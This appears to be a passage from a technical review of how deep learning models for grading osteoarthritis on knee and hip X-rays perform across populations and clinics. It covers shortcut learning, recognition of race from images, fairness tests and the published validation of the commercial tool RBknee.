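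A different grading convention was probably not the main problem in Bangladesh. A model trained only on American grades made errors no larger on the hospital X-rays than on American ones, and its disagreements with the three radiologists were scattered over grades 0 to 3 rather than concentrated between two adjacent grades. The local grades may have helped mainly by supplying suitable cutpoints and more examples of how each grade looks in a noisy image.

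### The model and the radiologists

Alam and colleagues do not claim that the adapted model grades as well as a radiologist. Its QWK of 0.823 measures its agreement with the consensus of three readers. A majority vote cancels out many individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than any one reader. A fair comparison would set the model's average agreement with each radiologist against the radiologists' average agreement with one another, on the same knees.

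| | Model and radiologists | Between radiologists | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, direct transfer | 0.784 | 0.849 | −0.065 (−0.112 to −0.018) |
| Teleradiology, best strategy | 0.764 | 0.869 | −0.105 (−0.125 to −0.084) |

The spread of grades can't explain either difference, because both figures in a row come from the same patients. Even after training on 600 of the teleradiology X-rays, the model agreed less closely with the radiologists on those images than it had at the hospital with no local training. The radiologists agreed very well with each other on the teleradiology images, so unreliable grades are not the cause. Alam and colleagues suspect that the model still hasn't fully adapted to the variety of the images, and propose using it to flag X-rays for a radiologist to read first.

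The same three people supplied both the training and test grades. Joint training could therefore have fitted the model to their particular grading habits, and it might agree less with other Bangladeshi radiologists.

### New clinics and repeated training

All the clinic X-rays came through one company, which employs one of the paper's authors but had no part in the analysis. Alam and colleagues caution that the cohort doesn't represent Bangladesh as a whole, let alone South Asia.

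The data split kept patients separate and balanced the grades, but it did not keep the 219 centres separate, so a clinic's X-rays could be in both the training and test data. The ungraded archive also came from these centres. The QWK of 0.823 therefore probably measures performance at clinics whose other X-rays were used to develop the model. A clinic that joins the service later, with its own machine and settings, might see results closer to those of direct transfer. Holding out whole centres would test this.

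All the results also come from a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The confidence intervals show how much the scores would vary with different patients, but not with a different seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes ten networks for diagnosing eye disease that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied on photographs from different types of camera, in ways the standard test did not reveal. The teleradiology X-rays posed a similar challenge for KneeFS-Net, so another seed might have given a direct-transfer QWK noticeably above or below 0.656.

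Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how variation between random seeds affects comparisons between models. If accuracy typically varies by one percentage point between seeds, a difference of about one point is unreliable however many patients the test includes, and a convincing difference must exceed three points. The best strategy's lead over direct transfer is far larger than that, but its lead in accuracy over unsupervised domain adaptation is only 1.1 points (67.4% against 66.3%).

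The design of KneeFS-Net seems to matter less. Alam and colleagues gave two much larger general-purpose networks the same pretraining and joint training, and these networks reached a QWK of 0.811 and 0.815 on one group of 200 teleradiology knees, compared with 0.819 for KneeFS-Net. A rebuilt version of KL-FuseNet, the model that Alkhatatbeh and colleagues fine-tuned to 80.0% accuracy in Guangzhou, reached 0.755, but it also scored below the original's published result on the OAI, so the copy may be imperfect. Part of KneeFS-Net works on the image's frequencies, where grain is prominent, so a different network might have lost less performance when transferred directly. The team reports no direct-transfer results for the other networks on the teleradiology X-rays.

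## Tests between other countries, and between similar Western cohorts

A model can lose accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital even when the patients are similar to those it was trained on. A drop in accuracy abroad is therefore evidence about the population only if it is larger than the drop at such a hospital. Neither Alkhatatbeh and colleagues in Guangzhou nor Alam and colleagues in Bangladesh had a second American cohort for this comparison.

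A better design would give one model three tests: on patients from its own hospitals, on similar patients elsewhere, and on a different population elsewhere. The extra loss from changing population would then be

extra loss = accuracy on similar patients elsewhere − accuracy on the different population.

Even this figure would include any difference in X-ray equipment or readers between the two outside hospitals.

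### An American-trained model in South Korea

In *Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction*, Yoon, Yon and colleagues (2023) trained a program called MediAI-OA on 44,193 OAI X-rays. The program measures the joint space, detects osteophytes and assigns a KL grade, with grades 0 and 1 merged. They tested it on 400 X-rays from 102 patients with knee pain at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital in Seongnam, just outside Seoul. Half were standing views with the beam passing from front to back, and half were Rosenberg views, for which patients bend their knees 45 degrees, further than in the OAI.

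Two knee surgeons and a radiologist supplied the reference grades. The program matched these grades on 83% of the X-rays, with a kappa of 0.768. This is unweighted kappa, which counts all errors equally, so it can't be compared with QWK. With about four X-rays per patient, the true accuracy could be about seven points higher or lower. Yoon and colleagues report no accuracy for OAI X-rays, so we can't tell whether the program was less accurate in Korea.

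The program's errors suggest that it tends to grade these X-rays higher than the doctors did. It detected osteoarthritis in all 238 X-rays that the doctors had graded 2 or above, but also in about 32 of the 162 that they had graded 0 or 1. The Korean doctors may require a clearer osteophyte for grade 2 than the OAI's readers do. The Rosenberg views could have the same effect if the joint space looks narrower in a more sharply bent knee. Separate results for the two views would help decide between these explanations, because the patients and readers were the same for both.

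### A Chinese hip model in America

The study closest to the three-part test is of hips, which doctors also grade from 0 to 4 on the KL scale. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model for automatic severity grading*, collected 20,745 hip X-rays from two hospitals of Jilin University in China. They trained a network on 80% of the X-rays, kept the rest for the home test, and then tested the network on a third Chinese hospital, in Shandong, and on a sample of OAI participants.

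| | Home test | Shandong | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hips | About 4,150 | 1,928 | 1,249 |
| Grades 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 (%) | 55 / 29 / 12 / 2 / 2 | 40 / 38 / 17 / 3 / 2 | 62 / 24 / 13 / 1 / 1 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 90.0–91.7% | 85.1–88.1% | 80.2–84.4% |
| Success rate for grade 1 | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| Accuracy expected from the mix of grades | – | 89.4% | 91.7% |

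(The published Shandong counts add up to 100 hips too few. The accuracy and success rates fit if grade 2 had 334 hips instead of the printed 234, so the table uses 334.)

The last row shows what the accuracy would have been if the network had kept its home success rate for each grade. Its actual accuracy was 2.7 points lower in Shandong and 9.4 points lower on the OAI hips.

The home result may be slightly too high because some patients may have had one hip in the training set and the other in the test set. The 20,745 hips came from 13,966 people, so many patients contributed both. Comparing the two outside tests avoids this problem. If the network had been as accurate on each grade in the OAI as it was in Shandong, it would have scored 87.9% on the OAI. It scored 82.3%, a drop of 5.6 points that the different mix of grades doesn't explain.

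Differences between graders probably don't explain this loss, because the same surgeons seem to have graded the American and Chinese hips. Xu and colleagues describe a single procedure for all their images, in which two surgeons graded each hip without knowing where it came from and a third settled disagreements.

The 5.6-point drop still combines the effects of switching to American X-rays and to American volunteers. Xu and colleagues suspect different imaging protocols or poorer image quality, but they tested neither. They also didn't standardise the physical scale of the images, so the same hip could look larger on one machine than on another. The OAI participants were about seven years older on average than the Chinese patients, and they were research volunteers rather than hospital patients.

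### Knee grading between the OAI and MOST

For knee models, most of the Western evidence comes from training on one of the two American cohorts, MOST and OAI, and testing on the other. In an early example, *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (2018), Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oulu in Finland, trained a network on 18,376 MOST images and tested it on 5,960 OAI knees. QWK was 0.83 and the mean squared error was 0.48. The team had used other OAI knees to choose the best versions of the network, so the test was not completely independent.

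The study reports no result on MOST itself, but two later models provide a comparison. KL-FuseNet and KneeFS-Net were both trained on the OAI and had mean squared errors there of about 0.35 and 0.38, on knees with almost the same mix of grades. The model trained on MOST, the other American cohort, had a squared error 25% to 40% higher. Some of that difference may come from the newer networks' design.

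In *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs*, Tiulpin and Saarakkala (2020) trained on 19,704 knee images from OAI and tested on 11,743 from MOST. QWK was 0.82 both on OAI participants held out of training and on MOST, so performance appears not to have dropped between cohorts.

The grades in MOST were much more spread out, however, which raises QWK. From the published counts, the variance was 1.15 in the OAI images and 1.93 in MOST. The QWK approximation then gives

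OAI: mean squared error = (1 − 0.82) × 2 × 1.15 = 0.41

MOST: QWK = 1 − 0.68 / (2 × 1.93) = 0.82

The 0.68 in the second line is the mean squared error that Tiulpin and Saarakkala report for MOST. Their squared error rose by about two-thirds while QWK stayed the same. KneeFS-Net's squared error rose by about 70% between the OAI and the Bangladeshi teleradiology clinics.

A model can therefore lose about as much performance between two American cohorts as another model lost in Bangladesh, even though OAI and MOST participants stood in the same kind of positioning frame. The choice of images may be the main reason. The team kept only knees with scores for individual features such as osteophytes, which OAI readers had mostly recorded for people with osteoarthritis, so only 12% of the training images were grade 0, compared with 42% of the MOST images. A network trained on few normal knees may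 grade many of them too high.

### Ordinary X-rays and new readers

In 2018, Tiulpin and colleagues warned that their model might not work on X-rays taken without a positioning frame. Vaattovaara, Panfilov and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, later tested a MOST-trained model on 208 ordinary front-to-back knee X-rays (*Kellgren-Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis using deep learning*, 2025). According to *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, they had first validated it on 3,000 OAI participants. The 208 X-rays probably come from Finland, where the team is based, though the abstract doesn't include the hospital's name.

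Three radiologists, one still in training, and an orthopaedic surgeon graded the X-rays, and the mean of their grades was the reference grade. The model's QWK was 0.82. Its success rate, averaged across the grades, is a fairer basis for comparison and was 69%, compared with 67% for the 2018 model on OAI knees. The lowest success rate for any grade was 37%, and with so few X-rays the average could easily be off by several points.

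As in Bangladesh, the model agreed less with individual readers than with their consensus. QWK ranged from 0.74 for the trainee to 0.82 for the surgeon and averaged 0.78.

The equipment, stance and readers all differed in this test, with no visible loss of accuracy. KneeFS-Net similarly kept its accuracy at the Bangladeshi university hospital.

### Predicting which knees will get worse

Forecasting the disease is harder, because the relationship between a knee's current condition and how it changes later may vary between populations. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis*, trained a network on OAI data to predict which knees would worsen within four years, using one X-ray and the patient's age, sex and body mass index. The patients from outside the OAI came from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in New Taipei City, Taiwan, where two orthopaedic surgeons and a radiologist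 graded the X-rays.

| | OAI test set | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Knees | 578 | 274 |
| Mean age | 60.6 | 71.4 |
| Mean body mass index | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| Women | 59% | 79% |
| Starting grade 0–1 / 2 / 3 (%) | 57 / 31 / 12 | 30 / 54 / 16 |
| Knees that worsened | 15% | 43% |
| AUC | 0.808 | 0.709 |
| Worsening knees detected | 92% | 72% |
| Stable knees recognised | 71% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 71% |

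The network's accuracy was only three points lower in Taiwan than in the OAI, but this understates how much worse it performed. Far more knees worsened in Taiwan, so its accuracy there would have risen to 80% if it had identified worsening and stable knees as well as it did in the OAI. It missed 33 of the 119 knees that worsened.

The 0.10 drop in AUC is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.18 by a standard approximation. That range includes the 0.06 gap between internal and external tests in Gillani and colleagues' review, where most of the external data came from MOST. The drop in the Taiwanese test may therefore be no larger than the usual drop between two American cohorts.

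The Taiwanese team offers several explanations for the drop, including the patients' race and the hospital's lack of repeat X-rays and detailed clinical records. The missing data can't account for it, because the OAI figure of 0.808 also comes from a single X-ray and the three basic facts. Selection is a stronger explanation, because the study needed patients with a second X-ray about four years after the first, and people whose knees have stopped hurting seldom come back for one. OAI participants returned on a schedule, whether or not their knees hurt.

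*Multimodal Machine Learning-based Knee Osteoarthritis Progression Prediction from Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin, Klein and colleagues, 2019) describes the Western counterpart, an earlier network from Oulu trained on 4,928 OAI knees to predict a rise in KL grade or a knee replacement over about seven years. Using only the X-ray, it reached an AUC of 0.76 on held-out OAI knees and 0.79 on 3,918 knees from MOST. Adding clinical information and a radiologist's KL grade raised the MOST AUC to 0.80.

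One image-based model performed slightly better when it was moved from one American cohort to another, while the performance of a second fell by 0.10 when it was tested in Taiwan. The models also differ in design, in how far ahead they predict and in their definitions of worsening, so this comparison alone can't show that population affects performance.

### Does transfer learning reduce ethnic bias?

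A model that uses no images lost more performance between American cohorts than the Taiwanese team's model lost when tested in Taiwan. Li, Chan and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University developed the image-free model with American data and described it in *Development and validation of a generalisable survival model to predict osteoarthritis progression*. The network predicts how soon a knee will reach severe, painful osteoarthritis or need replacement. It uses 13 facts about the patient, including age, body mass index, diabetes, smoking and past knee surgery, but not race.

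The team trained the network on the OAI, then fine-tuned it on MOST participants from Alabama. They used the Iowa participants only for testing. The table gives the C-index, the chance that the network assigns the higher risk to the knee that reaches the end point first, out of two. As with AUC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | OAI | MOST, Alabama | MOST, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
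| OAI | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Alabama | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| OAI, then Alabama | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Part of the initial drop may come from the questionnaires. The OAI recorded whether people had taken anything for knee pain in the past year, while MOST recorded arthritis drugs they were taking nearly every day. The smoking figures also look wrong. The paper lists 15% of the OAI knees, 37% of those in Alabama and 61% of those in Iowa as belonging to current smokers. The Iowa figure is implausible for people aged 50 to 79, and fewer than half of the OAI knees have a recorded answer. A coding error like this would lower the C-index, as would a real difference between patients.

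Li and colleagues conclude that their approach "reduces bias from ethnic or demographic overrepresentation in training datasets", but their experiment doesn't test this. They give no results by race, and both cohorts are American and mostly White, a limitation they acknowledge. They also warn that the model may do worse in other ethnic groups without further adaptation.

The pattern of gains doesn't support the claim either. The Alabama centre has a larger share of Black participants, and the Iowa centre is predominantly White. If fine-tuning had mainly corrected for too few Black participants in the OAI, the C-index should have risen more in Alabama, but it rose by 0.03 there and by 0.07 in Iowa. The network more likely adjusted to something the two MOST centres share, such as the wording of the questions or the higher rate of severe disease.

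The gain in Alabama could even be due to chance. Li and colleagues report P < 0.0001, but they calculated it by resampling the test data 1,000 times and applying a t-test to the results, apparently treating them as 1,000 independent measurements. That makes almost any difference look significant. The standard deviations of the two C-indices, 0.029 and 0.026, are about as large as the gain.

Li and colleagues also suggest that diabetes and heart attacks became more important to the model because they are more closely tied to bad outcomes in MOST. But they compare Alabama patients who reached the end point with OAI patients who reached it. Within Alabama, diabetes was less common among the knees that reached the end point (13%) than among all knees (17%).

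The study shows that fine-tuning can help a model perform on another American cohort, although the C-index on the original cohort fell from 0.75 to 0.69. To test the claim about ethnic bias, the team could calculate the C-index separately for Black and White participants before and after fine-tuning.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table sets the results side by side. Grades are percentages of the outside test set, and a dash marks a missing figure.

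| Study | Input | Move | Grades 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Result at home | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Knee X-ray | OAI to South Korea | 41 (0 and 1) / 16 / 16 / 27 | – | Accuracy 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Hip X-ray | Jilin to Shandong | 40 / 38 / 17 / 3 / 2 | Accuracy 91% | 87% |
| Xu and colleagues | Hip X-ray | Jilin to OAI | 62 / 24 / 13 / 1 / 1 | Accuracy 91% | 82% |
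| Tiulpin and colleagues, 2018 | Knee X-ray | MOST to OAI | 39 / 18 / 26 / 13 / 3 | – | QWK 0.83 |
| Tiulpin and Saarakkala | Knee X-ray | OAI to MOST | 42 / 16 / 16 / 18 / 8 | QWK 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Vaattovaara and colleagues | Knee X-ray | MOST to ordinary X-rays, probably Finnish | – | – | QWK 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Knee X-ray, age, sex, body mass index | OAI to Taiwan | 30 (0 and 1) / 54 / 16 / 0 | AUC 0.81 | 0.71 |
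| Tiulpin and colleagues, 2019 | Knee X-ray | OAI to MOST | – | AUC 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | Clinical facts only | OAI to MOST | – | C-index 0.75 | 0.61 and 0.60 |

Only the two hip rows compare a similar and a different population using the same model and, it seems, the same readers. Performance fell more in the different population, but the X-ray protocol also changed. The three nearly identical QWK results are hard to compare because their test sets have different or unknown spreads of grades, and two of the results have no home result beside them.

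When forecasting models were tested on a different American cohort, the change in performance ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.15, and the loss in Taiwan falls within that range. So these studies don't show that knee models lose more performance when moved to another population than when moved to another cohort in the same country.

The Emory X-rays, which cover Asian, Black and White patients from the same hospital system, would allow a stronger test. Radiologists could grade a sample from each group without knowing the patients' race, and researchers could then run an OAI-trained model on all three samples. The hospitals and radiologists would be the same for every group, and the researchers could match patients by age and KL grade.

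## How a model can recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A neural network can identify which OAI clinic took a knee X-ray. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on OAI images, and it identified the correct clinic more than 95% of the time. Random guessing among four or five clinics would be correct 20% to 25% of the time.

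The clinics also differed significantly in their patients' demographics and outcomes. A network trained to predict an outcome could therefore reduce its error by recognising the clinic and predicting that clinic's average. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and Koback and colleagues call the clinic a "potential shortcut". Their result means that the images contain information that identifies the clinic, but a model that predicts pain or KL grade might not use it.

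### What gives a clinic away

The OAI's positioning frame fixed how participants stood, but many other things can differ between clinics. Detectors vary in sharpness and noise. The voltage and dose a technician chooses affect the contrast between bone and soft tissue and how grainy the image looks. Each manufacturer's software sharpens edges and adjusts brightness differently. Many clinics place a metal letter beside the knee to mark left or right, and its shape and position vary. Technicians also aim the beam slightly differently, so more of the thigh may show at one clinic than at another.

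Cropping the image to the joint, as Hill and colleagues did for their pain network, removes the letters. It can't remove noise or sharpening, which affect the whole image. The grain in the Bangladeshi teleradiology X-rays could be a cue of this sort. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays by covering parts of the image, a method Pierson and colleagues used on knees. According to the paper, this method can miss a shortcut in the same place as the disease.

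In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system with 12 X-ray devices. They summarised each image with a network trained only on everyday photographs. The scanner was the largest source of variation between the summaries, and a simple classifier distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly.

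### A useful score with no information about knees

Suppose clinics A and B each have 100 patients, and 30 patients at A and 60 at B have severe pain. A network that recognises only the clinic gives everyone at A a score of 0.3 and everyone at B a score of 0.6.

To calculate the network's AUC, we pair each of the 90 patients in severe pain with each of the 110 others, which gives 9,900 pairs. The network ranks a pair correctly when the patient in severe pain is from clinic B and the other is from clinic A (60 × 70 = 4,200 pairs). In 4,500 pairs, both patients are from the same clinic, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half correct.

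AUC = (4,200 + 4,500 / 2) / 9,900 = 0.65

The network cannot tell painful knees from painless ones, although that result suggests a modest ability to do so. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, within either clinic and at a third hospital, where it gives everyone the same score or scores that depend on whether an image looks more like A's or B's.

The shortcut becomes an ethnic bias if the clinics serve different ethnic mixes. Suppose 10 of A's patients and 50 of B's are Black, the rest are White, and pain is equally common in both groups within each clinic. A doctor follows up everyone who scores above 0.5, which means everyone at B.

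| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Share in severe pain | 55% | 41% |
| Patients in severe pain whom the network flags | 91% | 53% |
| Other patients whom the network flags by mistake | 74% | 24% |

The network's average score matches the true rate of pain among both Black and White patients, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. But the network, which does not use race, misses nearly half of the White patients in severe pain and flags most of the Black patients who are not in severe pain.

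The same bias could arise in MOST, because the racial mix differs between its two centres.

Two simple tests would expose this network. Researchers can calculate the AUC within each clinic, or train the network on some clinics and test it on another, as Pierson and colleagues did with the OAI's recruitment sites. Holding out a clinic is more realistic, but a drop in performance there is ambiguous, because a network that uses only the joint could also do worse if the new clinic's images are noisier. The within-clinic AUC avoids that problem, but it needs enough patients at each clinic.

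### A hip fracture network that relied on the hospital

Badgeley and colleagues studied a network that seems to have worked much like the one in the example. It detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used no image, only details such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the network was using, the team kept all 207 test X-rays with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures. They repeated this, matching the two groups more closely each time to reduce differences other than the fracture.

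| How the team chose X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also on hospital factors | 0.52 |

The last value has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may not have detected the fractures themselves at all. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

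However, the network's design made this outcome likely. The team deliberately kept the network simple, shrinking the X-rays to 299 pixels across and reducing each image summary to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, which left little room for information about a thin fracture line. The training set also had only 572 X-rays with fractures.

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to results from a better hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random selection and after matching, although the Australian data included fewer factors to match on. The Australian model was trained on more fractures, worked at higher resolution and first cropped the image to the hip joint. Badgeley and colleagues think the cropping may have helped.

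### Recognising race from an X-ray

Networks can recognise both the clinic an image came from and the patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was at least 0.98 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and about 0.96 to 0.98 elsewhere.

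The study also included X-rays of bones. The AUC for telling Black from White patients was about 0.91 on neck X-rays. On hand X-rays, which had only about 140 test images, it was 0.87 in one of the paper's tables and 0.91 in another.

Gichoya and colleagues could not find the feature that lets networks recognise race in X-rays. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of chest X-rays, where dense bone appears, made little difference. When the X-ray was divided into nine sections, a network given just one section did almost as well, for most sections, as a network given the whole image. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment could still recognise race, so they weren't simply recognising the hospital.

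Race may be harder to detect in knee X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, mentions a network for knee osteoarthritis that could not identify patients' race. This appears to be Pierson and colleagues' pain network. If so, the network is less likely to have narrowed the racial gap in pain by recognising Black patients. But the paper gives no figures, and one network's failure to identify race doesn't mean that knee X-rays contain no trace of it.

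### Why recognising race does not mean using it

Training a network to recognise race shows only that the image contains information about race. Researchers also examine networks trained to detect disease. They freeze all the filters and replace the final diagnostic layer with a new one trained to predict race from the same internal features. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.86 for identifying Black patients.

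Even this doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on race. Suppose a network describes each patient with two features, x and y, and diagnoses disease from their sum. A patient with x = 3 and y = 1 gets the same disease score, 4, as a patient with x = 1 and y = 3. If x tends to be larger than y in Black patients and smaller in White patients, a new final layer can recognise race from x − y, even though the diagnosis doesn't use that difference. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* makes this argument with coloured shapes, using the same two features to separate both the colours and the shapes, but with different weights.

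Gichoya and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability". Their experiments measured recognition, not whether the models used it, and they acknowledge that the study established no new disparities in performance. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake in *SHORTKIT-ML* when they cite Badgeley and colleagues' results as a case of scanner identity "predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy". The perfect score was for identifying the scanner. The evidence that the network relied on hospital factors comes from the matching experiment.

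Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, separately measured how well networks recognise patient characteristics and how much they use them, on 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. To measure use, they subtracted from the internal features of six general-purpose networks the part that a linear equation could predict from a patient characteristic. They then retrained the final layer and measured how far the AUC for ten chest findings fell.

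| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Black or White race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Race was easier to detect in the networks' features than heart failure, but removing the information about heart failure harmed the diagnoses 12 times as much as removing the information about race. The networks still detected findings more accurately in some racial groups than in others, with an average AUC gap of 0.069. The diagnoses' small dependence on race is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

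The subtraction was incomplete. A more flexible classifier could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. The diagnoses also came from a simple final layer on top of frozen networks. A network whose filters had all been trained on the disease could use race in ways this method would miss.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A more direct approach is to change how much information about an attribute a model encodes and see whether its fairness also changes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure for this, developed on chest X-rays.

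Researchers gave a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for an attribute such as age, both using the same filters. During training, they multiplied the attribute's corrections to the filters by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the filters to encode age more strongly, while a negative factor reverses the corrections so that the filters lose information about age. They trained 125 networks, with five random seeds for each of 25 factors.

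They measured how well each network's frozen features predicted the attribute. They also measured unfairness, or how much the rates of detected disease and false alarms differed between groups, as in the last two rows of the table for clinics A and B. If networks that encode the attribute more strongly are consistently less fair, the attribute is acting as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues checked the procedure by altering the training data. Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average three years older than those without it. By removing patients, the team made one version of the data that widened this gap to 11 years and another that balanced the ages. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness.

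| Diagnosis and attribute | Correlation | P |
|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Lung fluid and age, wider age gap | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Lung fluid and age, balanced ages | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race (Black or White) | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The procedure detected the shortcut that the team had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. Networks that encoded age about equally well could differ widely in fairness, so the strength of encoding alone is a poor guide to whether a model is fair. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% after training on the data with the wider gap.

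Race acted as a shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so this bias was avoidable.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model was unfair for some reason other than a shortcut, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they counted as evidence of a shortcut for lung fluid, and it would have been statistically significant at the same correlation with twice as many networks. The procedure can also give misleading results when a group has few patients, so it would not be suitable for Asian Americans in the OAI.

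A better test for the OAI's clinics would be to give a pain or grading network a second output that predicts the clinic, then vary how strongly the network's filters encode the clinic. If the differences between Black and White participants shrank as the filters encoded less about the clinic, that would show the network had been using the clinic as a shortcut.

Faster tests for shortcuts exist, but some raise false alarms. Cajas and colleagues combined more than 20 tests in one software package and tried 12 on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Three wrongly indicated a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven tests to indicate a shortcut eliminated the false alarms.

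### Recent studies of bone X-rays

*Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that shortcuts are widespread and lists implants, manufacturers' image styles and annotation habits among the possible cues. Studies that test directly for shortcuts in bone images are harder to find.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models for Hand Fracture Detection* (2026) asked general-purpose AI models to guess patients' age and sex from hand X-rays. Their age estimates were off by more than ten years on average, and most did no better than chance at guessing sex. The study takes this as a sign that the models don't rely on such cues to detect fractures. But a model's internal features may reflect a patient's sex even if the model can't name it when asked. The study didn't examine those features or include race in its tests.

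Bone-age software, which estimates how mature a child's skeleton is from a hand X-ray, shows a racial gap. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models and chronological age* (2026) compared the estimates with children's actual ages. One model's estimates differed from actual age by 5.3 months on average for Black children and 2.4 months for White children, and the other two models also had larger differences for Black children. Shortcut testing could show whether the gap depends on the models recognising race, but not whether the estimates are wrong, because children of the same age can differ in bone maturity.

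## What is known about the patients behind an approved commercial tool

A hospital that buys grading software usually can't retrain it or inspect its internal workings for shortcuts, so it has to rely on what the manufacturer, regulators and outside researchers have published. For RBknee, a program from the Copenhagen company Radiobotics, the main published tests cover 421 American volunteers and fewer than 300 European patients. None of these tests includes results by race or ethnicity.

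RBknee analyses an X-ray in under three seconds and drafts a report for the doctor. The tool has been on the market since November 2019 and is certified in Europe as a class IIa medical device, according to Grand Challenge's *RBknee*, a register entry based on the company's own information. The entry describes the target population as all knee X-rays with suspected osteoarthritis, with no limit on where the patients live.

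### The American clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared RBknee on 27 August 2021, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Radiobotics chose KOALA, a similar knee program from IB Lab, for this comparison.

Innolitics' *RBknee* reproduces the clearance summary. Radiobotics tested the program only on the OAI. Two physicians supplied the reference grades, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. In the table, sensitivity is the share of knees with a finding in which the program detected it, and specificity is the share of knees without the finding that the program correctly marked as not having it. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

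| Finding | Images | People | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL grade 2 or above | 4,279 | 421 | 88% (85–91%) | 87% (84–89%) |
| Joint space narrowing | 4,279 | 421 | 82% (79–86%) | 87% (84–90%) |
| Osteophytes | 2,427 | 289 | 89% (87–91%) | 78% (72–84%) |
| Sclerosis | 2,329 | 272 | 84% (80–87%) | 87% (84–90%) |

The summary doesn't break down the 421 people by race, age or sex. It doesn't identify the training images either, so a buyer can't tell whether the network had trained on other OAI participants.

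If the 421 people resembled the whole OAI, about 77 were Black and about ten were neither Black nor White, which is too few for any useful estimate. Roughly a fifth of the knees with osteoarthritis would have belonged to Black participants, enough to estimate the tool's sensitivity in their knees to within about seven percentage points. An estimate with that margin would reveal a large performance gap but could miss a moderate one.

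The overall sensitivity of 88% rules out very little about a minority group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case, in which every error falls on one group:

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

The share should be the group's share of patients with the disease. With an overall sensitivity of 0.88 and a share of 0.2, the group's lowest possible sensitivity is 1 − 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.40. RBknee could in principle have missed 60% of the Black participants' osteoarthritic knees and still achieved the published overall sensitivity. A gap that large is unlikely, but only results by race can rule it out.

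Those results would take little work to produce. The OAI records each participant's race and makes its X-rays available to researchers, so Radiobotics, or anyone else with access to the software, could calculate sensitivity separately for Black and White participants.

### Fifty patients in Copenhagen

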